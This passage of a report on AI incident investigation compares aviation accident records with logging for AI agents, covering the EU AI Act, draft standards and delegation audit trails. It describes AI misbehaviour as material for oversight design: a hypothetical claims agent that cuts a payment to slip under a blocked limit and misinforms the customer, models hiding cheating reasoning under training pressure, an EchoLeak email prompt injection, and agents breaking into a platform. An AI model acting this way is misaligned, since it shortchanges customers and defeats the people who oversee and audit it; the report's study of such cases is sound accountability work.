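The NTSB is independent, but it cannot change a rule or fine anyone. It makes recommendations, which the FAA has to answer but may decline. More than seven years passed between its recommendation for 25-hour recorders and the final rule. US law bars people who sue for damages from using the board's conclusions as evidence, which gives witnesses and companies less reason to withhold facts from investigators.

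The NTSB has too few specialists of its own to understand every aircraft, so it lets the airline, the manufacturer, the FAA and others contribute experts as parties to the investigation. The NTSB keeps control of the findings and of what anyone publishes. This arrangement brings in the necessary knowledge, but from people whose employers have something to lose.

### Routine monitoring and confidential reports

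Airlines also study flights on which nothing went wrong. Many aircraft carry a quick access recorder, which stores much the same data as the flight data recorder but has no crash protection and makes the data easier to download. Software compares each flight with limits the airline has chosen. For example, it might flag every approach flown more than 20 knots too fast at 500 feet.

An analyst then reviews the flagged flights. Some flags come from faulty sensors, and others have a good explanation, such as an instruction from air traffic control. The analyst may also need to know what the crew were thinking. At many airlines, only one trusted person, often a representative of the pilots' union, can identify the crew and call them. The airline can also look for patterns across flights. If many crews arrive too fast at one runway, the cause may be the approach procedure, in which case retraining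 one pilot would not fix the problem.

International standards require this kind of programme for operators of airliners above 27 tonnes. In the United States it is voluntary, and the FAA generally agrees not to punish pilots on the basis of the data. The software finds only the deviations it is programmed to detect, and a flight can stay within every limit while something dangerous develops.

Confidential reporting can reveal some of what the instruments miss. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Some weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to spread such warnings.

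Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can usually avoid an FAA penalty, though not for a crime or an accident. A data recorder can show that an aircraft descended too early, and the pilot can explain in a report that the chart was confusing. Reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports does not show how often a problem occurs.

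An insurer could use both methods. Software could flag payments far below the invoice. A claims handler who noticed the agent misreading photographs taken in poor light could report it without accusing a colleague.

### Alaska Airlines flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, a door plug came off the side of Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a Boeing 737-9, at about 14,800 feet as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening some airlines use for an extra emergency exit. The crew landed safely 14 minutes later, and eight people had minor injuries. The account below comes from the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) unless it names another source.

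Investigators extracted the voice recording without trouble, but it contained nothing from the flight. The airline's manual told crews to cut power to the recorders after an accident if they could, but nobody did so in time. The remaining audio began about an hour and 20 minutes after the plug came off, well after the aircraft had landed.

The recording would have been valuable because the pilots had struggled to hear each other, the cabin crew and air traffic control. Without it, investigators had to rely on interviews. The pilots said they heard an unbearable noise after taking off their oxygen masks and putting on their headsets. It came from the microphones in the masks, which stay on until someone closes the storage box and presses a reset switch. Investigators then watched the airline's simulator sessions and found that the three instructors taking part had not known about this use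 of the switch and had not been teaching it. They found this training fault without the recording, but they could not check the pilots' memory of what each had said.

The flight data survived and showed that the cabin lost pressure at 5:12:33 pm. The quick access recorder held more measurements of the pressure system, along with data from the eight previous flights. These records helped investigators reject a fault in the pressure system as the cause. Such a fault had seemed plausible because a warning light for the system had come on during four earlier flights, including one on each of the two days before the accident. The manufacturer of the pressure controllers traced the fault to a microchip, and data from the latest two of those four flights showed the backup controller taking over with no effect on cabin pressure.

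Investigators inferred the real cause from the wreckage. Searchers recovered the plug but not the four bolts that should have stopped it from sliding upward. Scrape marks showed that the plug had moved up before it moved outward. Bolts tearing loose would have marked their holes, but some of the holes were undamaged, with their enamel intact. The NTSB concluded that the bolts were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

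Investigators still had to explain how an unbolted plug had stayed in place for about 150 flights. They removed the bolts from the matching plug on the other side of the aircraft and found that lifting it took an estimated 150 pounds of force or more. Boeing engineers used acceleration data from the last nine flights to estimate how the aircraft's motion had affected the lost plug, and found that its effective weight had at one moment fallen from 63 pounds to about 25. The NTSB concluded that the plug had crept upward by fractions of an inch on earlier flights until it came free.

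Routine monitoring was unlikely to catch this. Cabin pressure was normal on the accident flight until the plug came off, and a crew member on the preflight walkaround could not have seen the gap growing.

### The removal that nobody recorded

The bolts were missing because of a repair at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, four months before the accident. On 1 September 2023, workers there found five faulty rivets beside the plug. To replace them, somebody had to open the plug and take out its bolts. Boeing's rules required a removal record listing the steps for putting the parts back and the inspections that had to follow, but nobody created one.

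The NTSB rebuilt the events from production records, an internal message tracker, emails, texts, photographs, timecards and badge logs. One production record was false. A contract mechanic had signed that he had replaced the rivets on 6 September, but Boeing's inspectors found that somebody had only painted over them. His employer, Spirit AeroSystems, said he had confused the aircraft with another he was working on that day.

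On 17 September someone wrote a note in the message tracker to warn that workers would need to write a removal record before opening the plug. According to another note the next morning, a mechanic was opening the "door". The plug was open by 10:53 am that day and stayed open until at least 5:09 pm on 19 September. At about 6:39 that evening an employee sent a photograph of the closed plug in a conversation about refitting the cabin interior. Three of the four bolts were missing, and the position of the fourth was hidden.

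No one investigators questioned admitted to knowing who had opened the plug, who had closed it or why there was no removal record. Badge logs showed that the door manager and four members of his team were at the aircraft on the morning of 18 September, but not what anyone had done there. Employees did not usually badge in to their normal work areas. Boeing kept security video for only 30 days, so the footage was gone long before the accident.

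On 20 September a quality inspector gave final approval to the job that included the rivets. She told investigators that this meant checking each step for a signature and did not involve looking at the aircraft. By then interior panels covered the plug. Her approval recorded what she had checked, but it did not show that the bolts were there. An insurance manager's approval would be similarly weak evidence that a payment was correct if the manager approved it because every field on the form was filled in.

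A later search of Boeing's records found paperwork for 62 occasions since 2018 on which workers had opened or removed such a plug, and every one had a removal record. The search could not detect openings that left no paperwork, so it does not show that every opening was recorded. To find those, as with a claim missing from a ledger, an auditor would have to start from something outside the records, such as the condition of the aircraft.

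The NTSB did not need to name the mechanic to determine the probable cause, which was Boeing's failure to provide the training, guidance and oversight that workers needed to follow the removal process. The instruction for removing parts was hard to use and had caused compliance problems for at least 10 years. The NTSB also listed the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing cause, and asked the agency to keep its audit records for more than five years so that inspectors could spot repeated problems. An FAA team would have found it much harder to fault its own agency.

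Boeing took part in the investigation, and in June 2024 one of its executives told reporters that the company knew which crew had closed the plug. The interviews had not established this, as the executive later agreed, and Boeing did not have permission to release investigative information. The NTSB stopped giving Boeing access to new information from the investigation.

The investigation lasted 17 months, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The board then met in public to consider the accident, as its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said in *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the In-Flight Separation*. All this work was for one accident, in which nobody died. If only one in 1,000 of the insurer's claims went wrong, the insurer would have 10 new cases every day. It could fully investigate very few of them, such as those involving a large loss or an error that had probably affected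 many customers.

### Proposals for an AI flight recorder

Researchers have proposed flight recorders for AI for nearly a decade. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that robots and other autonomous systems should continuously record their sensor data and relevant internal states, so that investigators could find out how and why one caused an accident. In 2020 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman recommended audit trails for AI modelled on flight recorders. Ezell and colleagues, whose proposals for keeping agents' logs are described above, also borrow from aviation. They cite a classification that traces an accident from the unsafe act to the conditions around it, then to supervision, and finally to the organisation, much as the NTSB traced the missing bolts to Boeing's training.

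A regulator or industry body could set a minimum record for every AI agent and add to it whenever an investigation failed because a field was missing, which is how aviation built its list of parameters. AI developers could also follow aviation in keeping the recorder separate from the machine it records. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with access to a user's computer that altered the system until the computer stopped working. If the only log had been on that computer, the user might have lost the log too.

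One objection is that a fixed list of parameters suits aircraft better than agents. Every airliner has an altitude and an airspeed, but agents do tasks as different as settling claims and writing software. The decisive fact may be a sentence in a document the agent read, and nobody can define a parameter for that sentence in advance. A standard could still require the time, tool, request and result of every tool call, but it would also have to require copies of the documents. These would make the record much larger and fill it with private information.

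Privacy would therefore be harder to protect than in the cockpit. A cockpit voice recorder captures a few employees at work and soon overwrites the recording. The insurer's recorder would hold photographs of customers' homes, their bank details and perhaps their medical history. It would have to keep them for years, because a wrong payment can take much longer to discover than a crash.

A recorder that covers only the agent's runs would also miss earlier causes, just as no recorder on flight 1282 could have captured what happened at Boeing's Renton factory. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. As Ezell and colleagues recount, the company suspected that several training changes had each looked beneficial alone but together caused the problem. A transcript could show the flattery but not those changes, so investigators would also need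 records of training, testing and updates, the AI equivalent of Boeing's factory paperwork.

Like a cockpit voice recording, a chain of thought can show what an agent was considering before it acted, but training can make it less reliable as evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers penalised models for reasoning about how to cheat on their tasks, and the models learned to hide the behaviour. Some commenters on the 25-hour rule feared a similar effect on pilots. If the insurer wants its agent's reasoning to remain useful as evidence, it should be wary of training the agent to make that reasoning look good.

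AI also lacks an established counterpart to the NTSB. After OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI and outside research groups investigated. A company that chooses its own investigators can limit what they see, whereas the NTSB can subpoena evidence. Creating such a body for AI would require a law, staff who understand the systems, and a rule for choosing the few incidents that deserve months of their time.

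AI investigators have one advantage over aviation investigators because they can rerun the event they are investigating. Suppose the insurer suspects that a hidden instruction in a plumber's invoice changed a payment. It could run the agent 100 times on the original claim and 100 times with the instruction deleted, in a test system that moves no money, and compare the amounts. A clear difference would be good evidence that the instruction affects what the agent pays, even if the instruction does not appear in the agent's reasoning. The comparison works only if the insurer has kept the same version of the model, its system prompt, and the customer's policy and documents as they were when the agent handled the claim.

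## Deciding what an AI system's record must contain

Agents do much more varied work than airliners, so it is easier to start with the questions a reviewer will ask, then identify the fields (items of information) that would answer them, than to start with a list of parameters.

| Question | Fields |
|---|---|
| Who or what acted? | The agent's identifier and the account it used |
| On whose authority? | The person or agent that assigned the task, the limits they set, and when the authority began and ended |
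| What was running? | The versions of the model, system prompt and scaffolding, and the model's settings |
| What did it work from? | The request, documents and images, as the agent received them |
| What did it do? | Every tool call in order, with its full request and result, including calls that failed |
| Which rules applied? | Each automatic check, the version of the rule behind it, and the outcome |
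| Did a person approve? | The approver's identity, what the approver saw, the decision and the time, or an entry stating that no approval was necessary |
| What changed as a result? | Confirmation from the system that carried out the action, such as a bank |

Every entry also needs a time and a shared case number, for the reasons that emerged from the flash crash.

The approval row is the easiest to fill in badly. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) cites a requirement from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards, to log the approver's identity, the time, the parameters of the action and the outcome. The parameters matter because a manager's approval of a $1,900 payment to one customer does not cover a $2,900 payment to another. A blank approval field could mean that nobody had to approve the payment, that somebody should have but didn't, or that somebody did and the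 software failed to record it.

Version numbers are easy to leave out because they do not change from one insurance claim to the next. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes software for finding gaps in companies' compliance with the EU AI Act, counts a log as a gap if it is not tied closely enough to the system version for someone to reproduce the result. It also flags logs that are kept by hand or cover only a sample of events. An insurer that logged one claim in 20 would have no log for 95% of the customers who complained.

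### Evidence for the causes of an incident

An accident investigator has to test several explanations for the same event, so the record must contain the evidence needed to distinguish them. Ezell and colleagues identify the evidence required for each of their three kinds of cause, described in the opening section.

System factors, which stay the same from one use to the next, include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding. A fault in any of them can cause a whole class of incidents. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to a change in the system prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. An investigator with only the conversations would see the strange replies but not the instruction behind them. To test for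 system factors, investigators need the system prompt, the logs of each scaffolding component, and a change log showing what the developer altered in each version.

Contextual factors are specific to the task. The request may be ambiguous, a tool may be unavailable or give the agent too much access, or a document may be misleading. Evidence of these factors comes from the user's request, the outside material the agent read, and each tool's version, the access it gave, its errors, and its state before, during and after use. Ezell and colleagues give the contents of a shopping cart as an example of a tool's state. At the insurer, the state might be how much cover remained on the customer's policy before the payment.

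Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent handles the task. The framework divides them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. The insurer's agent could overlook the second page of an invoice, mistake the cost of materials for the total, choose a lower amount to avoid a referral, or send the right amount to the wrong account. Any of these errors can leave a customer with too little money, and the agent's reasoning text, responses and actions help an investigator tell which one occurred. "Cognitive" here describes faults in behaviour and does not assume that the agent thinks as a person does.

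In 2025, researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in the AI assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could infer that the scaffolding had failed to filter the email and block the harmful output. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for the user's request, or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. These faults might need different repairs. To tell them apart, an investigator would want the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning text. Checking Microsoft's repair would also require the change log for Copilot's defences.

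A record needs more than the model's inputs and outputs, because scaffolding can alter text before it reaches the model or after it leaves. If a program at the insurer cut each invoice to its first page, the model's log would contain a one-page invoice with no sign that anything was missing. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend logging each component separately. They would include only a redacted log and the exact system version in the incident report itself.

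### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets logging duties for high-risk systems. Some fall on the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and others on the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives the main clauses, and a guide by Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), adds the clauses on keeping the logs.

| Provision | Duty |
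|---|---|
| Article 12(1) | The system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 12(2) | It must be able to record events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, the provider's monitoring after sale, and the deployer's monitoring in use |
| Article 12(3) | Systems for remote biometric identification must be able to record four specified items |
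| Article 19(1) | The provider must keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| Article 19(2) | A provider that is a financial institution must keep them with its records under financial services law |
| Article 26(5) | The deployer must monitor how the system operates |
| Article 26(6) | The deployer must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, with the same rule for financial institutions |

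Other EU or national laws, especially those on personal data, can change the six-month minimum. A deployer that finds a serious incident must report it first to the provider, then to the importer or distributor and the authorities, as the appliedAI Institute's *record keeping* page explains. Under Article 21(2), authorities can demand the logs a provider controls, according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026).

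For most high-risk systems, the Act specifies the purposes of the log but not its fields. *ComplianceAtlas* treats the system's identifier, the time, the input, the output, the operator and any risk flags as mandatory. This is a reasonable interpretation, but Article 12 contains no such list. The Act also does not define traceability and has no concept of a step in an agent's run. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* points out that a model and several tools working in sequence count as one AI system with one provider and one deployer. A provider could therefore argue that a log of claims received and amounts paid was sufficient, even if it omitted every tool call between them.

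Such a log might satisfy part of the recording duty but still be of little use to the people who must oversee the system under Article 14. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can support a legal finding only if it preserves the meaning of events and the relations between them. For example, if the log contains a manager's approval and a payment, a reviewer still needs something that connects the two before finding that the manager approved that payment.

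The Act is more precise about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people, usually at a distance and without their active participation, by comparing their faces or other physical traits with a database. The log must be able to record:

- the date and time at which each use started and ended
- the database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

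The last item supports a separate rule that at least two competent people must confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, migration, border control and asylum uses where they consider it disproportionate.

This minimum covers matches but not unsuccessful searches. A reviewer could check how many of the matches were wrong. But if the system failed to recognise someone who was in the database, the image might not be in the log, so the reviewer could not work out how often such failures occurred.

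The EU has postponed these duties through an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, the starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the change partly to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

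A system already on the market when its compliance date arrives comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. A company could therefore avoid the logging duties for years by leaving an old design largely unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

Annex III probably does not cover the insurer's agent, since it includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but does not mention household claims. If the insurer kept records for only the Act's six-month minimum anyway, it could not answer a customer who complained after seven months. It would do better to base the retention period on how long customers have to complain or sue.

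### The draft standards on logging

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. The two relevant standards are both drafts. The public enquiry on prEN 18229-1, a European standard on logging, ran until 20 August 2026, according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*. Voting on the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, ended on 10 February 2026, and a catalogue entry for the European version gives a publication date of 14 June 2027.

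The European draft covers how to implement logging, how to use risk management to choose which events to log, what providers and deployers need for monitoring, and the special rules for biometric systems. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German electrical engineering association, adds that the draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for design guidance.

The international draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), requires logging functions to let a reviewer trace connections between events, but only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. It groups the events that trigger a log entry into three categories. The first is ordinary operation, which includes software errors, unusual inputs, and user requests and their outcomes. The second is automated monitoring for attacks, unwanted bias and model drift, a gradual change in how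 well the model fits its task. The third is human oversight, which triggers an entry when people intervene.

The draft lets each organisation decide, based on risk, which events to log, but requires it to explain the choice in its technical documentation. There, the organisation must also justify the accuracy of any timestamps and specify what happens if the log runs out of memory. An auditor could compare these explanations with the log, and so would have more to check than under Article 12 alone.

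According to VDE, the required contents are mainly about errors: the error code and message, its severity, the operation that failed, any retries or fallbacks, and whether the system escalated the problem. Whether this would help the insurer's customer depends on how the insurer's engineers classify a payment blocked by a spending limit. If they treat it as a failed operation, the log will contain both the $3,400 attempt and the retry at $1,900, but if they treat it as normal operation, the log may contain only a successful payment.

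According to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. An insurer could therefore record almost everything during the agent's first months and drop a field only after checking that no investigation had needed it. Starting with a short list would cost less, but the insurer could not later fill in data it had not recorded.

While the standards are unfinished, AESIA's non-binding guide offers a longer list of common fields. These include the model's version and settings, the input data and its source, the outputs, security information and links to other records. The general list has no separate entry for a person's approval or for the effect of an action, but the guide's example of a system that recommends employees for promotion does include the final decision and the reasons for it.

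### Recording how people and systems share the work

A log can include every input, output and tool call without showing whether a person or the system made the decision. In 2026, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argued that this makes ordinary event logs insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI systems do together. Suppose a claims handler sees the agent's recommendation of $1,900 in the kitchen-floor case and clicks "accept". The log may record the handler as the decision-maker whether the handler read the policy and reached the same figure or assumed that the agent had already checked the policy.

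The paper proposes adding six kinds of information:

- changes in who has authority over the task
- the system's declared role and the role it plays in practice
- the points at which a person exercises oversight
- attempts to repair a misunderstanding
- signs that the person and the system are working from the same understanding
- who owns the final decision

Corrections are especially easy to lose from the record. A handler might tell the agent that it has confused the materials figure with the total, and the agent might acknowledge the correction but reuse the old figure two steps later. A log of only the final outputs would omit the correction, so reviewers might blame the handler for an error he had pointed out.

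The paper applies its scheme to an invented hiring process and to *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case. The airline's chatbot told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, although another page on its website said he could not. A tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's answer and ordered it to pay about C$812. The case shows how a system's declared role can differ from its actual one. A company may regard a chatbot as a guide to its website, while customers use it to get decisions about refunds.

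One invented process and one court case cannot show how often the extra fields would settle a dispute. Some of these fields are also hard to record objectively. Software can log which documents a handler opened and when, but someone has to judge whether the handler understood them. The paper interprets Article 12 as requiring such records, but the article does not mention them. An insurer could start with the fields its software can capture automatically, such as documents opened, amounts changed and corrections typed.

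### Recording delegation between agents

Responsibility becomes harder to trace when one agent assigns part of its work to another. Each log then holds only part of the decision, as *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) observes. If the agents belong to different companies, there may also be no common way to collect the evidence. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes this problem for personal data that passes through several organisations.

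*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. It proposes a way to audit work that agents delegate to one another, and gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that he cannot cancel. Each company may have a log showing that its agent did what the previous one asked. To find out who should refund the user, someone has to follow the request through all three agents.

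The draft defines four types of record:

| Record | Contents | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | What people and agents said to each other, including approvals and refusals | The customer's claim and the agent's reply |
| Action | What happened when an agent used a tool or service | The order to pay $1,900 |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, for what, and with what limits | The claims agent lets a payment agent pay up to $2,000 for this claim within ten minutes |
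| Authorization transition | A change in what an agent may do, who made it and why | A manager raises the agent's limit to $5,000 |

All records of a task share a trace identifier. Each record can also include the identifier of the event that led to it, so a reviewer can work back from a payment to the request that started it. A delegation chain lists every party through which authority passed, for example from the head of claims to the claims agent and then to the payment agent. No party may remove or reorder earlier names.

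A reviewer can work out what an agent was allowed to do at any moment by putting the authorization transitions in order. Suppose the manager raised the limit at 10:05, so that a $4,000 payment was within the agent's authority at 10:10 but not at 10:00. A record of only the current permissions would make a payment at either time look proper. The reviewer can also check the delegation records, because an agent that may pay $2,000 should not be able to authorize a second agent to pay $3,000.

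Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that each party record its own part of the exchange. A bank, for example, would log the order it received, even if the agent reported sending a different one. They acknowledge that this fails if an outside service refuses to keep records or if all the parties collude. Their September 2026 draft has no formal standing at the IETF and leaves the exact field names and formats for later. An insurer that runs its own agents could still adopt the trace identifier and the four record types now, but it would have more difficulty getting those records from an outside agent, such as one that takes bookings for a plumber.

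### Full text, personal data and storage

The insurer could store each document in full or save space by storing a summary. A summary of the kitchen-floor invoice might read "floor repair, $3,400". It would omit the split between materials and labour, and any hidden instruction a fraudster had planted. The person or program that wrote the summary would have chosen what to keep before anyone knew what the dispute would be about. Summaries are useful for finding a case, but the insurer needs the original documents to settle a dispute.

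Text is cheap to store. If each transcript contained 20,000 tokens, or about 80 kilobytes, 10,000 claims a day would produce roughly 290 gigabytes a year. At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing a full year's transcripts would cost about $6 a month. An agent's software often sends the model the whole conversation again at every step, and saving each of these inputs separately might multiply the cost by ten. Five 3-megabyte photographs with every claim would take up about 55 terabytes a year, which would cost about $1,100 a month to store. The insurer needs the photographs for its claim files anyway, so the transcript can refer to them instead of holding a second copy.

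Such a reference should include a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. If anyone alters the file, its hash will almost certainly no longer match. *Traccia* (2026), which describes a platform for recording AI activity, stores hashes of inputs and outputs together with the model's identifier. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that action records refer to tool results by hash and that the text be stored elsewhere. This works only if someone keeps the file, because a hash can confirm that a file is the original but can't be used to recreate it.

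Privacy is a stronger reason than storage cost to record less. *Traccia* removes or replaces sensitive information before a record leaves the system, which protects customers if someone steals the log. But this can remove evidence. If the software replaced every bank account number with the same label, a reviewer could not see that the agent had paid the wrong account. Replacing each number with its own code would let the reviewer compare accounts, and the insurer could keep the key to the codes in a separate store that fewer people can access.

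Codes still carry a privacy risk, because an identifier that lets an auditor link one customer's records lets anyone else who sees it do the same. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that the trace and the delegation chain can reveal who took part in a task and roughly how large it was, even without the text. They suggest encrypting the identifiers so that only particular auditors can read them, or using a different identifier with each service where nobody needs to match the records.

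Retention periods involve the same conflict. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it for investigations and risky uses, such as financial decisions. They cite Anthropic, which stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Under agreements with some approved customers, the developer stores nothing by default. An insurer that relied on a vendor's 30-day copy would have no transcript if a customer complained after three months, so it has to keep its own.

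### Why a second run may give a different result

Ezell and colleagues also want investigators to be able to re-run incidents, which they say requires the same model version, runtime environment and settings, including the temperature and random seed. Re-running a claim may therefore not be easier for the insurer than storing every step, even if it still has the model.

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random in proportion to these probabilities. The temperature controls how often it picks a less likely token. The computer generates its random choices from a number called the seed, so reusing the seed should produce the same choices.

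Even with the same seed, a rerun may not reproduce the original output, because computers round numbers and the order of the calculations can change the result. In a common format for such calculations, 100,000,000 plus 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. Subtracting first gives 1. The chips that run large models may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests they are handling. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but they can change the choice between two almost equally likely tokens, and everything the model writes afterwards may then differ too. If each token had a 99.99% chance of coming out the same, a run of 4,000 tokens would match completely only about 67% of the time.

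By June, the policy database may also contain a newer version of the customer's policy, and the vendor may have withdrawn the model that the agent used in March. The insurer can solve the first problem by giving the model the stored results of the original tool calls instead of querying the database again. This works only if the log contains the full results, so re-running the agent cannot replace keeping them.

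Re-running a claim still helps show how an agent tends to behave. Suppose the agent paid $1,900 in 60 of 100 re-runs and escalated the claim in the other 40. The insurer would learn that its agent often mishandles such claims and that other customers may have lost money. The re-runs would not show whether the agent paid or escalated the claim in March. The insurer can reproduce the results of its payment rules more reliably, because an ordinary program that compares an amount with a limit should give the same result every time.

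### One disputed claim, field by field

A full record of the kitchen-floor claim might look like this. The rules and amounts are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case number | 20418, on every entry below |
| Agent and account | Claims agent 12, using an account that no person or other agent shares |
| Authority | The head of household claims put this version into service on 2 March, to settle claims of up to $5,000 |
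| Model and settings | Exact model version, scaffolding version, temperature and seed |
| System prompt | Version 31, including "refer any blocked payment to a claims handler" |
| Inputs, 12 March, 09:14:02 | The customer's email, three photographs, and an invoice for $1,900 in materials and $1,500 in labour |
| Tool call 1, 09:14:05 | Policy database returned version 7 of the policy, which covers materials and labour for water damage, with nothing for the customer to pay |
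| Tool call 2, 09:14:09 | Order to pay $3,400 |
| Policy check | Blocked under version 3 of the payment rules: water damage above $2,000 needs an assessor's report |
| Chain of thought | "Materials alone are $1,900, which is under the limit" |
| Tool call 3, 09:14:12 | Order to pay $1,900 |
| Policy check | Allowed under version 3 of the payment rules |
| Human approval | None requested; none required for this amount |
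| Effect | Bank confirmed $1,900 paid on 13 March; letter told the customer that her policy excluded labour |

With this record, the insurer can see that the agent should have passed the claim to a handler after the first order failed. The policy covered labour, so the letter was wrong. Unless an assessor finds a problem with the claim or the invoice, the insurer owes the customer another $1,500.

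Removing the blocked order from the record would do the most damage, because the $1,900 would look like the agent's assessment of the claim and the reviewer would have no reason to examine the spending limit. If the record kept the order but not the result of the policy check, the reviewer would see the amount fall from $3,400 to $1,900 within three seconds and not know why. The record also needs the rule's version number. By June the limit might be $4,000, and without the version number the agent would appear to have stopped for no reason.

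If the system prompt were missing, the reviewer could not tell whether the agent had ignored an instruction or followed one. Version 31 of the prompt contained an instruction to refer blocked payments. An earlier version might have contained one to settle within the limit wherever possible, and then the fault would lie with whoever wrote it. If the model version were missing, the cause of this payment would still be fairly clear, but the insurer could not identify other claims that version had handled or re-run this one properly. The temperature and seed matter only for the re-run.

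The record must contain the policy text because the agent might have received the wrong version. If the database had returned version 6, which excluded labour, the agent would have had a reason to pay less, and the insurer would need to repair the database. A log entry that read only "policy retrieved" would not show whether the database returned the wrong version or the agent misapplied the right one. The reviewer also needs the invoice to confirm that $1,900 was the cost of materials and to check it for a planted instruction.

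Without the agent's identifier and account, the insurer could not be sure that the agent, rather than a claims handler, had ordered the payment. The authority entry shows whether anyone had permitted the agent to settle such claims and who was responsible for that decision. If the approval entry were blank, the reviewer would have to ask the claims department whether anyone had agreed to the lower amount. If the bank's confirmation were missing, the reviewer could mistake the order for proof of payment. The reviewer would not learn of the false statement about labour unless the insurer had kept a copy of the letter.

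Without the case number, the record would still contain every other fact, but the reviewer would have to guess which policy query belonged to which payment. At 10,000 claims a day, the agent handles about seven a minute around the clock, and more than one might involve a payment of $1,900.

In this case, losing the chain of thought would do the least harm, because the invoice and the two orders already suggest that the agent dropped the labour cost to get below the limit. But if the invoice had shown only a total and the agent had made only one order, the chain of thought might be the reviewer's only clue to where $1,900 came from. Even then, the reviewer could not be sure it gave the real reason.

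## Keeping the record complete and protected from alteration

The record of the kitchen-floor claim can settle the dispute because it contains the blocked order for $3,400. A record is complete if it contains every event it should, and it has integrity if nobody has changed it since the software wrote it. Methods that protect integrity do little for completeness, so an auditor has to test for both.

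### Who writes the record

In most agents, the scaffolding also writes the log. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks in *Hearsay* and found that only the scaffolding wrote the log in all of them. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the software. The other three kept a log to which the software could only add entries. A language model made these judgements from the source code, and another vendor's model agreed on 15 of the 16.

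The paper's title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's statements about its own conduct do not prove what it did. An agent's account of its own actions is the same kind of testimony. If the insurer's agent ends a run with the summary "paid all covered costs", an auditor would have to check that against the policy and the bank's records.

A record can be incomplete even when no one intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several together, SWE-agent refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. It left replies out of the record in 19 of 28 runs with one model, either for this reason or for one other. Those records contained nothing false, but nothing in them showed that replies were missing.

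Careful reading is a poor defence against altered records. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each and asked three people per record to tell the altered ones from the originals. A majority of the three recognised 37% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals. The AI reader that best separated altered records from originals recognised 49% and wrongly flagged 5%.

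The insurer can instead put a separate program, called a gateway, between the agent and its tools. The agent has no password for the payment system, so every order must pass through the gateway. The gateway logs the order before passing it on, and adds the reply when it arrives. If something crashes in between, the log still contains the order, without a reply. Neither the agent nor the staff who maintain it can write to the log store. To capture the system prompt and the reasoning text, the insurer needs another recorder between the scaffolding and the model.

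Dai and colleagues tested this arrangement by keeping their own ledger outside the scaffolding and comparing it with the agent's record in both directions. On one set of runs, using rules they had fixed in advance, the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The runs were programming tasks in an environment the researchers controlled. An insurer's systems would probably produce more false alarms, because payments can fail, arrive late or go through twice.

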